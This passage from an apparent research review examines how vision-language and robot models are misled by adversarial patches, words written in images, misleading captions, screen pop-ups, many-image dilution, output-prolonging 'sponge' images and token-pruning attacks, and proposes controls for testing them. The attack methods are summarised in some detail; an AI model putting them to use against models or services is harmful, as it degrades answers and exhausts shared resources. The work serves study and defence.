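Together, the two objectives add about 5 to 11 percentage points. The contagious objective alone adds 2 to 3 points, and the 3 points on Mantis-Eval are about 7 of 217 questions. That gain assumes a success rate of 70.3% without the objective, but elsewhere the appendix gives this rate as 61.1%, which would make the gain about four times as large. The extended version doesn't explain the discrepancy.

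The appendix shows one example in which clean tokens attended more to the first two images after the attack. It also reports a "contamination index", which multiplies each clean token's attention to an altered token by the difference between their internal vectors and averages over all pairs. The index rose from 0.14 without the contagious objective to 0.31 with it. The printed formula can't produce values this high, because averaging over $N$ altered tokens limits the index to $2/N$, and two images contain hundreds of tokens. The researchers probably scaled it differently, in which case the increase may still be real. But as with Attention Hijacking, the attack optimises this attention directly, so the increase is weak evidence that the model misreads the clean images.

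Averaged over seven models and five benchmarks, LAMP succeeded in 75.8% of cases, compared with 56.3% for the strongest earlier attacks. This headline result has a similar limitation, because any wrong answer counts as a success and the main comparisons give no error rate for unaltered images. Some of the counted successes may therefore be ordinary mistakes. That would help explain why the attack appears to work better on the unseen Qwen-VL-Chat, at 79.9%, than on the model used to compute it, at 71.9%. On NLVR2, which asks true-or-false questions, guessing alone would produce an error rate near 50%.

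Wrong answers also don't show that the model misread a clean image. One of the paper's illustrations asks whether it is snowing in all the images, and a model could answer incorrectly by misreading only an altered image. The problem is greater with NLVR2 because each question concerns only two photographs. If the attack altered both, there was no clean image to misread.

### Controls for occlusion and lost influence

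A plain control patch of the same size, in the same place, shows how much damage comes from putting anything there. Random noise is a reasonable choice, but it doesn't show whether the model is reacting to recognisable content. Wang, Xu and Li therefore also tested an ordinary picture of a second robot arm. Averaged over the four task sets, the picture reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 68% to 4% and π0's from 92% to 45%. Much of the effect of a patch that looks like an arm may therefore come from the model's normal response to arms, so a test of such a patch needs both the noise and the ordinary picture as controls. For an altered image in a multi-image prompt, the equivalent controls are random noise of the same strength and a different clean image in the same position.

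The patch should also not cover anything the task requires. Lu and colleagues chose positions that did not cover the objects in the test scenes, but in the simulator they pasted the patch onto the camera image, so it could still hide the arm as the arm moved. The noise patch lowered success on one task set from 84.7% to 71.2%, with large differences between tasks, while success on the other three sets changed much less. That pattern would make sense if the patch covered something important in a few tasks.

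Patch size creates the same problem. On OpenVLA-oft, success fell from 79.8% with a patch covering 3% of the image to 20.8% with one covering 10%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the patch dominating the model's view, but a larger patch also hides more of the image, and only noise patches of each size could separate the two effects. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) runs a greater risk of confusing them because it uses attention maps to place the patch on the regions that matter most for the instruction, where even a blank square could make the robot fail.

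One result is evidence against occlusion as the main cause. When Wang, Xu and Li's defence blocked attention to suspicious tokens in the vision encoder, OpenVLA's success rate under the UADA patch attack rose from 0% to 69% on one task set, close to the 78% it achieved without a patch. Blocking tokens can't recover anything hidden behind the patch, so most of the information needed for the task must have remained visible.

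Scoring the untouched inputs separately is the most direct test of lost influence, and neither the robot studies nor LAMP reports it. In a multi-image prompt, a tester can ask only about a clean image, such as the colour of a car in image 3, and compare the model's accuracy when the other images are clean, noisy or adversarial. If accuracy drops only when the other images are adversarial, that would show they disturbed the model's reading of image 3. The tester should name the image clearly and check that the model isn't answering about a different one.

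For a robot, the tester can keep the patch fixed and move the target object. Let $\pi(x)$ be the movement that the model outputs for image $x$, and let $x_L$ and $x_R$ be two images that differ only in whether the object is on the left or the right. With patch $p$ in both images, the object's influence on the movement is

$$I(p) = \|\pi(x_L, p) - \pi(x_R, p)\|$$

If this difference stays large with a noise patch but falls close to zero with the adversarial patch, the object has lost its influence. If it stays large with both and the robot still fails, the model is responding to the object but planning the movement wrongly, as it might when it mistakes the patch for its arm. Published success rates count both cases as the same failure. The closest existing evidence that an attack harms an untouched input comes from Wang, Xu and Li, who found that VLA-Hijack made the tokens at the real arm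 less robot-like. This shows that the arm's representation was damaged, but not how much the arm still influenced the movement.

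## Testing distraction by ordinary text and images

A sticky note, a stray photograph, a wrong caption or a pop-up window can change a VLM's answer without any computed perturbation. Most tests of these distractors measure accuracy, not attention, so they can't by themselves show that the distractor captured attention. The best evidence about attention comes from tests with words written inside pictures.

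### Words written in a picture

In a typographic attack, someone adds text to an image to change how a model classifies it. If the word "Goose" appears across a photograph of a cat, CLIP may label the cat a goose. Goh and colleagues described this weakness in 2021, and *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) traced it to particular attention heads.

They first trained simple classifiers on CLIP's class token after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the written word stayed low in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. They then added text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of the class token's attention to the image went to the text. In ViT-B, the smallest of five CLIP models, only a few heads gave the text a share more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the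 second half of the network.

To test causation, Hufe and colleagues kept the image fixed and changed the attention in these heads. They set the class token's weight on itself to $\alpha$ and rescaled its weights on the image patches:

$$w'_{\text{cls}} = \alpha, \qquad w'_j = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $j$ and $k$ index the image patches. Raising $\alpha$ weakened the attack and lowering $\alpha$ strengthened it, so attention in these heads carries the written word into CLIP's answer.

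This doesn't show that the word took attention away from the object. In the head that responded most to text, the class token attended more to the image as a whole when text was present, so at least part of the attention the text gained came from the class token's attention to itself, which seems to work as a sink in this head. Ordinary watermarks and copyright tags had the same effect, so a high share of attention on text is not a sign of an attack.

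Removing the heads is a possible remedy. Hufe and colleagues did this by setting the heads' contributions to the class token to zero, for from 8 of 144 heads in ViT-B to 29 of 288 in ViT-L. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet-100 images each model classified correctly, and the percentage of words it recognised in a separate reading test with a short list of options.

| CLIP model | No added word | Added word | Added word, heads removed | Added word, text blurred | Reading, all heads | Reading, heads removed |
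|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 55.5 | 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 79.8 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 65.8 | 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 83.7 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 63.5 | 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 83.2 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 65.1 | 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 74.8 | 54.5 |

Removal recovered 17 to 22 points of accuracy and lowered accuracy by less than one point on images without added words. But it also made the models much worse at reading, and simply detecting and blurring the text worked better on all five.

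In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) selected heads by the information they pass on, because a head can attend to a word but pass on something else. They then turned those heads' attention entirely away from the image ($\alpha = 1$). On photographs of objects with misleading sticky notes, average accuracy across five CLIP models rose from 45.6% to 82.4%.

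They also suppressed 20 random sets of heads in each model, each the same size as the selected set and drawn from the same late layers. On ImageNet images with added text, the average effect of suppressing a random set ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, depending on the model, while suppressing the selected heads gained 12.8 to 23.3 points. In the largest model, the best random set gained 12.6 points, almost as much as the 12.8 from the selected heads, so a comparison with only one random set could have been misleading.

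Scrambled letters produced nearly the same ranking of heads as real words in ViT-B, so the ranking mostly reflects how sensitive each head is to the appearance of writing. This makes scrambled letters a useful neutral control, since they look like text but don't name a wrong object.

Removing heads helps much less in a full VLM. Liu and colleagues removed the corresponding heads from the vision encoders of Gemma-3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, then asked multiple-choice questions about images with misleading text. In Gemma-3, accuracy rose by about one point, and removing a random set of heads worked equally well except on the hardest questions. Qwen3-VL had a modest but statistically clear gain, while the number of correct answers from InternVL3.5 changed by at most 3 out of 3,166. As Hufe and colleagues had warned, many VLMs pass the patch tokens to the language model, so the text can still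 affect the answer through those tokens.

### Misleading text beside a clear picture

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) put text next to the image instead of inside it. They tested ten VLMs on questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and the brands of websites. For all but the website questions, GPT-4o wrote a short description supporting the right answer and a similar one supporting a wrong answer. They also used unrelated passages from Wikipedia. The prompt warned that the text might contain errors.

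Their results for questions about photographs provide a worked example of scoring. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Added text | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 85.5 |
| Unrelated (neutral) | 79.4 | 83.7 |
| Misleading | 28.7 | 50.8 |
| Correct | 92.3 | 92.8 |

Let $\text{Acc}$ be the accuracy in each condition. Two differences separate the cost of having any extra text from the cost of what the text contains:

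$$D_{\text{presence}} = \text{Acc}_{\text{none}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{neutral}}, \qquad D_{\text{content}} = \text{Acc}_{\text{neutral}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{misleading}}$$

For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, $D_{\text{presence}}$ is close to zero and $D_{\text{content}}$ is about 51 points, so almost all of the measured harm came from the false content rather than the extra tokens. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the differences are about 2 and 33 points. With 1,000 questions, the 2-point difference may be partly due to chance.

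A large $D_{\text{content}}$ could still involve attention, because text relevant to the question may draw more attention than a random Wikipedia passage. The correct description is a better control, since it resembles the misleading one in relevance and sentence structure and so probably draws a similar amount of attention. Yet it raised accuracy to about 92% in both models. This suggests that the harm came mostly from the content of the misleading text, though only an attention measurement could confirm it.

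The total drop from no text to misleading text, about 51 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, doesn't show that the picture lost all its influence either. A tester can check this by giving the model the misleading text without the picture. Molmo-7B-D answered 18.7% of the questions correctly that way and 49.3% with the picture. GPT-4o scored 17.6% and 70.8%. These gaps show that the picture still had a considerable influence on both models.

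Deng and colleagues also report a text preference ratio. They take the questions where the picture alone and the text alone lead to different answers, then count how often the model's answer to the combined input matches each:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{p_{\text{txt}}}{p_{\text{txt}} + p_{\text{img}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{txt}}$ and $p_{\text{img}}$ are the proportions of answers that match the text-only and image-only answers. With misleading text, the ratio was 86% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 10% for Claude Sonnet. For Qwen2-VL-7B it was 29%, although its accuracy fell by 35 points. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither the text-only nor the image-only answer, so it can be low even when the text greatly reduces accuracy.

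Phi-3.5 also followed the text more often when the text came before the image. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model inherited a positional bias from its language model. Another possible explanation is the causal mask, which lets image tokens attend to misleading text only if the text comes first.

Irrelevant text can also change answers when it follows the image and question, where a causal mask prevents it from altering the tokens of either. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) tested this placement and found that accuracy generally fell, especially when the prompt presented the text as possibly related to the image, and that answers shifted towards "no". Such a shift can lower accuracy without reducing attention to the image, so testers should score questions whose correct answer is "yes" separately from those whose correct answer is "no".

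### An unrelated picture with a text-only question

A picture can also interfere with a question that doesn't need one. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) gave VLMs multiple-choice science questions from OpenBookQA with an unrelated photograph or, as a neutral control, an image of random pixels. They also tested the reverse case by adding unrelated facts or misleading descriptions to image classification questions.

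The table gives accuracy in percent. The first three columns of results are for image classification on Mini-ImageNet, and the last two are for OpenBookQA.

| Model | Image question, no added text | Unrelated facts | Misleading text | Text question, random pixels | Unrelated photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 92.0 | 87.1 | 13.6 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.3 | 93.4 | 43.5 | 62.4 | 56.4 |
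| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 95.6 | 94.1 | 73.0 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 98.9 | 98.5 | 94.9 | 79.9 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.3 | 99.3 | 96.3 | 85.9 | 77.5 |

The unrelated photograph lowered accuracy by 2 to 8 points compared with random pixels. Both conditions include an image, so the difference reflects the photograph's content more than the presence of image tokens. The study uses the random-pixel score as its baseline, so these results don't show how adding any image affects accuracy compared with a prompt without one.

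Cai and colleagues also count how often the distractor changes the answer, whether or not the answer was right. If 5% of answers change from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though the distractor changed 10% of answers. The change rate is therefore a better measure of influence than accuracy. But neither one measures attention, so they can't show whether the photograph captured any.

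### When text overrides the image, and when the image overrides text

In the older models, misleading text lowered accuracy far more than an unrelated photograph did, but the comparison is uneven because only the text supported a specific wrong answer. Unrelated facts usually lowered accuracy less than the photograph did. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, the photograph lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, while the facts did not lower it. The two tasks also differ in difficulty, and a model that classifies 99% of images correctly may be harder to distract.

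A fairer test uses the same conflicting image and text each time and changes which one the model has to report. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) takes this approach.

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) offers an explanation for why some studies find that text dominates and others find that images do. The paper's model separates the strength of the evidence in each input from the VLM's bias towards that type of input. It accurately predicted VLMs' choices for combinations of degraded images and text that it had not been fitted to.

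A VLM can follow the text even when it is biased towards the image. As a simplified example, suppose a blurred photograph supports "red" with a strength of 1 and a clear caption supports "blue" with a strength of 3. If the VLM weights visual evidence 1.5 times as heavily as text, the caption still outweighs the photograph by 3 to 1.5, and the VLM answers "blue". With a sharper photograph or a vaguer caption, the same VLM could answer "red".

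Deng and colleagues similarly found that models tended to follow the text when they were confident in their text-only answer and unsure of their image-only answer, and to follow the image when the reverse was true. A tester should therefore check how well the model answers from each input alone before concluding that one input hijacked the other.

### Pop-ups and adverts on screens

A computer-using agent is a model that reads a screen and chooses actions such as clicking and typing. *Caution for the Environment* (2024) tested agents in simulations containing pop-ups, search results, recommendations and chat messages. Neither the user nor the agent was malicious, and the distracting content was unrelated to the task. According to the summary of that study in *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), both general-purpose models and specialised agents could be distracted, and better perception of the screen did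 not reliably help.

These tests measured actions, so they don't show what the model attended to. Like an adversarial patch, a pop-up can also cause failures by covering something the agent needs, such as a button. A blank window of the same size, in the same place and with the same close button, controls for this. The tester should then separate actions that follow the pop-up's content from other mistakes.

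*MIRAGE-Bench* cites earlier findings that agents are more robust when they receive an accessibility tree, a structured text description of the screen, along with the screenshot. In its own test, the pop-up appears as extra elements at the end of that tree, so a failure there is distraction by text and provides little evidence about attention to the image. Warnings in the prompt may not help much, since *LaSM* (2025) cites an earlier study in which pop-ups severely disrupted agents despite safety prompts.

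Cai and colleagues measured distraction by screen content, though not in agents. When they attached unrelated app screenshots to OpenBookQA questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 69.3%, about twice the loss caused by an unrelated photograph. The text in the screenshots may explain the larger effect, but the screenshots may also have produced more image tokens.

### Newer and larger models

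Newer models seem much less vulnerable to misleading text beside an image, but no less vulnerable to irrelevant images. In Cai and colleagues' tests, misleading text lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score by 52 points and the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by only 3. The unrelated photograph lowered their scores by 6 and 8 points.

Larger models are less easily distracted in some cases. With misleading text, LLaVA-NeXT's text preference ratio fell from 86% at 7 billion parameters to 68% at 34 billion. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet also resisted misleading text better than their smaller versions, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku. With unrelated photographs, however, the larger Qwen2.5-VL model lost more accuracy than the smaller one.

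Larger CLIP models were not consistently better than smaller ones at resisting words written in images. On the sticky-note photographs used by Liu and colleagues, the smallest model scored 46.2% and the largest 42.5%, although the largest was over ten points more accurate on ordinary images. Among the VLMs they tested, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 were more robust than Gemma-3 before any heads were removed, even though all three model families date from 2025.

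More reasoning may make distraction worse. *Caution for the Environment* found that prompting agents to reason step by step made the screen easier to interpret but increased distraction. Cai and colleagues tested R1-OneVision-7B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On Caltech-101, an image classification benchmark, the most harmful added text lowered its accuracy from 96.5% to 84.7%, while the accuracy of the original Qwen model fell only from 99.1% to 97.2%.

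## Testing whether too much input overloads the model

A large number of harmless photographs or captions can distract a VLM, just as a single one can. People often use the terms "attention overload" and "denial of service" without distinguishing between two different harms. In attention dilution, relevant content gets less attention weight because the weight is spread over many other inputs, which can make the answer worse. In a running-cost attack, the model does far more computation than the request needs, even if its answer starts out correct. A model that gives every question the same refusal also denies service, but a short refusal takes little computation.

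A test for dilution measures accuracy as irrelevant content accumulates. A test for running cost measures output tokens, time and energy.

### How competitors dilute attention

The earlier formula for a token's lead in score describes dilution as well as capture. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) calls the effect of adding competitors "score dilution". The table shows this effect for a relevant token that scores 5 higher than each of its competitors.

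| Competitors | Weight of the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 100 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% |

The token would need a lead of 9.6 to keep 60% of the attention against 10,000 competing tokens. Each tenfold increase in competing tokens adds 2.3 to the required lead. An attacker can optimise an image to gain that extra lead, but ordinary content has only the lead it gets from the model's training.

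Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if a head's scores stay within a fixed range, every token's weight must approach zero as the input grows. They measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in two Gemma text models processing about 4,000 tokens of code. The gap averaged about 5.7 in the smaller model, which at that length limits any single token to at most about 7% of a head's attention. But the largest gap in the same model was 14.8, enough for one token to receive over 99%. A few heads may therefore still focus on the relevant content when the average head cannot.

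Trained models can also do better than the table suggests because relevant content usually spans many tokens. If 100 relevant tokens each have a lead of 5 over 10,000 competitors, together they receive 60% of the attention, the same share as one such token would receive against 100 competitors.

Some models also multiply their attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input length. With this scaling, a lead of 5 with 100 competitors would double to 10 with 10,000, and the token's weight would rise to about 69%. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a simplified model in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* to show why such scaling, which the Qwen models use, keeps attention selective. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) tested a text model and found that scaling that grew with position improved the retrieval of hidden facts more than a constant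 factor did.

Training on long inputs matters too. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a text model that at first could not find a short sentence hidden in long documents. After further training, which included long documents, the model found the sentence wherever it was placed in inputs of up to 34,000 tokens.

### Finding one picture among many

VLMs do much worse when the hidden item is a picture. *Visual Haystacks* (2024) is a benchmark of questions such as "For the image with a cow, is there a truck?", where only one image in the prompt is relevant. Xiao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran it on two recent models in *ReToken*. The table gives accuracy in percent. Every answer is yes or no, so guessing would score about 50%.

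| Images in the prompt | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.8 | 87.5 |
| 2 | 82.0 | 81.6 |
| 5 | 74.7 | 73.1 |
| 10 | 69.2 | 69.0 |
| 20 | 64.0 | 65.0 |
| 50 | 58.6 | 57.3 |
| 100 | 55.7 | 55.3 |

Both models lose more than five points with two images instead of one, and at 100 images they do little better than guessing. Larger commercial models may do better, since *MMLongBench* (2025) reports 85.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the version with one relevant image. But in *COHERENCE* (2026), a benchmark of documents that mix text and images, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro still lost about 4.5 points of exact-match accuracy for each additional image. Longer documents may also give the model more to match, so dilution may not explain the whole loss.

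Xiao and colleagues tested where the loss arises. Qwen3-VL-8B first processed all 50 images, then answered using only the stored keys and values of the relevant one. Accuracy rose from 58.6% to 80.7%, so most of the loss depended on the other images being available when the model answered. The remaining seven-point gap from the single-image score probably arose earlier. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to the relevant image's tokens absorbing distracting information from earlier images.

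The control doesn't show that dilution caused the larger loss, because it also identifies the relevant image for the model. That image may have had no advantage over the others for dilution to reduce. When Xiao and colleagues ranked images by the match between the question's average query and each image's average key, the relevant image came first in only 1.8% of cases with 50 images, about the same as chance. Averaging could hide a few heads that find the relevant image, but this result suggests that the models have trouble selecting it as well as keeping enough attention on it.

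Adding images usually adds tokens too, but a tester can separate the two effects by compressing the images. *More Images, More Problems?* (2026) averaged neighbouring image tokens to shorten the input without removing any images. It concluded that input length caused most of the drop in accuracy and the number of images caused less. This is consistent with dilution, though shortening the input also reduces the distance between the image and the question.

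### Long text between the image and the question

Long text can also reduce a model's ability to use a picture. In *Keep Images in Sight*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) placed up to 32,768 tokens of unrelated essays between an image and a question about it. At the longest length, the image's share of attention fell from 11.1% to 1.5% in a LLaVA model and from 5.7% to 1.4% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On DocVQA, a test of reading documents, the Qwen model's score fell from 93.5 to 52.6 out of 100.

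Dilution is only part of the explanation, because these models also encode position by rotating the query and key vectors, which makes the score between two tokens depend on how far apart they are. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of distance by changing the position numbers in a short prompt, as if thousands of tokens separated the image from the question, without adding any text. The effect depended on which positions changed. Moving the question 8,000 positions later lowered InternVL3-2B's accuracy on POPE's object questions by 11.2 points, while moving the image's keys back by the same distance lowered it by only 0.4 points.

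They also ran the reverse test, keeping all the long text but moving the image keys' positions closer to the question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's DocVQA score rose from 52.6 to 76.8, recovering more than half of what it had lost when the essays were added. The number of competing tokens hadn't changed, so distance must account for much of the loss. A tester who finds that a long document weakens the image's influence should run this kind of position control before attributing the whole effect to dilution.

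### What longer inputs and outputs cost

Each attention head compares every token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens. For $n$ tokens, that takes about $n^2/2$ scores, or 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 50 million for 10,000. Qwen3-VL's two sets of photographs mentioned earlier came to 3,300 and 12,400 image tokens, and the higher count takes about 14 times as many attention scores.

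The model stores the keys and values it has computed, so each new answer token needs only one new row of scores. Writing $T$ answer tokens after an input of $n$ tokens takes approximately

$$nT + \frac{T^2}{2}$$

scores per head. With an input of 700 tokens, a 20-token answer needs about 14,000 scores and a 10,000-token answer about 57 million. The answer is 500 times as long, but it needs about 4,000 times as many attention scores.

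However, attention is only part of the computation. The model must also run the rest of its network for every new token, which often takes more computation than attention does. *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2024) found that time and energy use rose roughly in proportion to output length, so prolonging the answer is an effective way to increase both.

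Attention capture can increase the model's computation only indirectly, for example by helping to make the answer longer. With ordinary full attention, the model computes the same number of scores whether one token receives 99% of the weight or all tokens share it equally.

### Images that prolong the answer

A VLM normally stops writing when it produces a special stop token. Gao and colleagues altered images to make that token less likely at every position in the answer. The alterations also made the model's word choices less certain and its internal vectors more varied, so it was less likely to follow its usual path to a short answer. They limited the image changes to 8/255 and the output to 512 tokens.

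The table gives average results for captions of 1,000 photographs from COCO.

| Model | Tokens, clean | Tokens, altered | Seconds, clean | Seconds, altered | Joules, clean | Joules, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10 | 319 | 0.2 | 5.1 | 10 | 407 |
| BLIP-2 | 9 | 227 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 16 | 322 |
| InstructBLIP | 64 | 140 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 152 | 316 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45 | 321 | 10.4 | 67.1 | 330 | 2,113 |

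Random noise barely changed the length, so the computed pattern caused the increase. Gao and colleagues report an average increase of 7.87 times, with a range from about 2 times for InstructBLIP to 32 times for BLIP. Models that normally write very short captions have more room for a large relative increase.

The attack did not target attention, but Gao and colleagues show heatmaps in which the model's focus spreads across the altered image, which they suggest is related to the longer answers. The maps come from Grad-CAM, so they don't show attention weights, and a long caption that mentions many objects might produce a more spread-out map anyway. Used alone, each of the three objectives lengthened BLIP-2's answers from 9 tokens to between 104 and 140. An attacker can therefore delay the stop token indirectly, by changing the text that would normally lead to it.

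Later attacks produced much longer answers. *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (2025) criticises earlier methods for optimising the image using probabilities from a single pass through the model. During generation, each new token changes the input for the next, so the answer may diverge from the expected one and stop early. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that the newer attack alters both the image and the prompt and can produce more than 10,000 tokens from one query. It also describes *LingoLoop Attack* (2025), which keeps the model generating repetitive text until it reaches its length limit.

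Most of these attacks need access to the model's internal values, but *ChronoPatch* (2026) presents a black-box attack. It also describes earlier work on other ways to increase resource use, such as making a robot's VLM reason excessively or targeting the memory and scheduling of the system that serves the model. Attacks on memory and scheduling can slow a service without shifting attention.

### When attention helps a sponge image work on new questions

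Wang and colleagues tested whether the attention term from their Attention Hijacking study could help a sponge image work on questions it was not built for. Their attack combined this term with an objective that lowered the probability of the stop token. They altered each image using one question, then tested it on InternVL-2.5 with five unseen questions and a limit of 10,000 output tokens.

With a perturbation budget of 8/255, answers to unseen questions averaged more than 6,000 tokens. The three comparison attacks also reached the limit on the original question, but at this budget their answers to unseen questions were much shorter. Targeting the stop token is therefore the direct way to increase computation, and the attention term may help the effect carry over between questions.

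The evidence for that second role is indirect. Unlike in the main fixed-reply test, the attack used only one wording of each question, so extra wordings can't explain its advantage. But the attacks also adjusted the image differently, and Wang and colleagues did not report a sponge test with only the attention term removed. The difference in adjustment could matter here because, in their fixed-reply test, replacing only their method of adjusting the step size lowered success on irrelevant questions from 99.6% to 74.7%.

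An average of 6,000 tokens could also mean either that all the answers were about that long or that 60% reached the limit while the rest stayed short. A tester should therefore report the share of answers that reach the limit as well as the average. The sample was also small, and the paper gives its size as 50 image-question pairs in one place and 30 in another.

### Attacks on models that discard tokens

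Many systems reduce the computation needed for long inputs by discarding image tokens that seem unimportant. This creates another way to make a model miss something in an image. Suppose a pruning rule keeps the 64 highest-ranked image tokens out of 576, and the tokens showing a traffic light rank around 50th. A perturbation that moves them to 70th place removes them from all later layers, even if it only slightly reduces the attention they receive before pruning.

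*Less Is More -- Until It Breaks* (2026) tested an attack that reorders the tokens in this way, causing wrong answers rather than extra computation. A model could answer correctly about an altered image without pruning but incorrectly with it, and models became more vulnerable as they kept fewer tokens.

These attacks work through the pruning rule. Attention plays a part only if the rule ranks tokens by attention, and many rules use other measures, such as how different the tokens are from one another. An attacker does not always need to know the exact rule. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) describes an attack called CAGE that targets the tokens most likely to survive when the pruning settings are unknown.

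The simplest check is to run the same altered image with and without pruning. If the answer is wrong only with pruning, the failure depends on pruning. The tester should also run the usual random-noise control with pruning on. An attention map taken after pruning isn't enough, because the discarded tokens no longer appear in it.

### What output and input limits prevent

An output limit restricts how much computation each answer can use. If a normal answer has 20 tokens, a limit of 512 allows an attack to make it about 26 times as long, while a limit of 10,000 allows 500 times. But an attacker can still make every answer reach the limit, and many such requests can overload a service. A low limit also cuts off legitimate long answers. For models that reason before answering, the limit must include the reasoning tokens, or an attack can prolong the reasoning instead.

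Stopping a caption after 512 tokens limits the computation it takes but does not correct the errors in it. Gao and colleagues found that, under their attack, the share of objects mentioned by BLIP-2 that were not in the picture rose from 12% to 52%.

Input limits prevent the largest prompts from exhausting memory. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, the older InternVL2 failed with 50 or more images because the input exceeded its maximum length or the available memory. A limit on total tokens controls resource use more directly than a limit on the number of images, since one high-resolution photograph can produce thousands of tokens. Neither limit stops a sponge image, which can have the same size and number of tokens as a harmless one.

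Current input limits are also high enough to allow dilution. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026) reports that the APIs for Gemini, OpenAI's models and Claude accept up to 3,600, 1,500 and 600 images per request, respectively. Those models may handle many images better than Qwen3-VL-8B, which was close to guessing at 100 images, but accepting a request doesn't guarantee that the model can find the one relevant image.

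## Checking whether attention caused the failure

The tests described so far don't show whether the shift in attention caused the failure. An attack usually alters the value vectors too, so a tester has to change the attention directly while keeping the input fixed.

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that an adversarial patch drew OpenVLA's attention away from the robot arm and nearby objects and onto itself, in both the first and last layers. A patch of random noise left the attention largely stable, so the shift wasn't just a response to having a patch in view. The paper also concludes that the distorted attention undermined the robot's performance, but the attention maps can't establish this because the patch may have changed the value vectors too.

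### Large weights with little effect

A token's contribution to an attention head's output is its attention weight multiplied by its value vector. If one token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, and a second has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5, their contributions have lengths of 0.09 and 0.5. An attention map would show nine times as much attention on the first token, although its contribution is less than a fifth as large as the second's.

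*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone:

$$c_{ij} = \| w_{ij}\, f(x_j) \|$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is token $j$'s value vector after the head's output matrix transforms it. The correction matters in real models. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that in GPT-2, a text model, tokens that received little attention could have much longer value vectors than tokens that received a lot.

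Value-weighted attention describes what a head passes on better than raw attention weights do, but it doesn't prove that attention caused the failure. It measures the length of each contribution vector but not its direction, so it can't show whether two large contributions cancel each other out or whether a long vector affects the choice between the right and wrong answers.

Studies that remove image tokens suggest that attention weights only partly indicate which tokens matter. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* found that many image tokens with high attention weights were unimportant for carrying image information to the text. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) blocked the text tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B from attending to selected image tokens. Blocking the 90% with the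 least attention left performance stable, while blocking the 10% with the most cut the TextVQA score by more than half, so the important tokens were mostly among those with high attention. The low-attention tokens may matter more than this test suggests, because the unblocked image tokens could still get information from them.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about this problem in text models before VLMs became common. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested this mainly on recurrent networks that read a text word by word and then apply a single attention layer.

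Attention weights did not consistently match gradient-based importance, and changing them did not consistently change the prediction. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradient-based importance averaged 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. For one negative review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" with essentially no change in the prediction. In some cases, such as medical notes that the model classified as describing diabetes, changing the weights did change the output.

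Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network causes the mismatch by mixing information between words before the attention layer. In a simpler model without this mixing, the correlation on IMDb rose to about 0.65. The same concern applies to VLMs, because the vision encoder mixes information between image patches before the language model attends to them.

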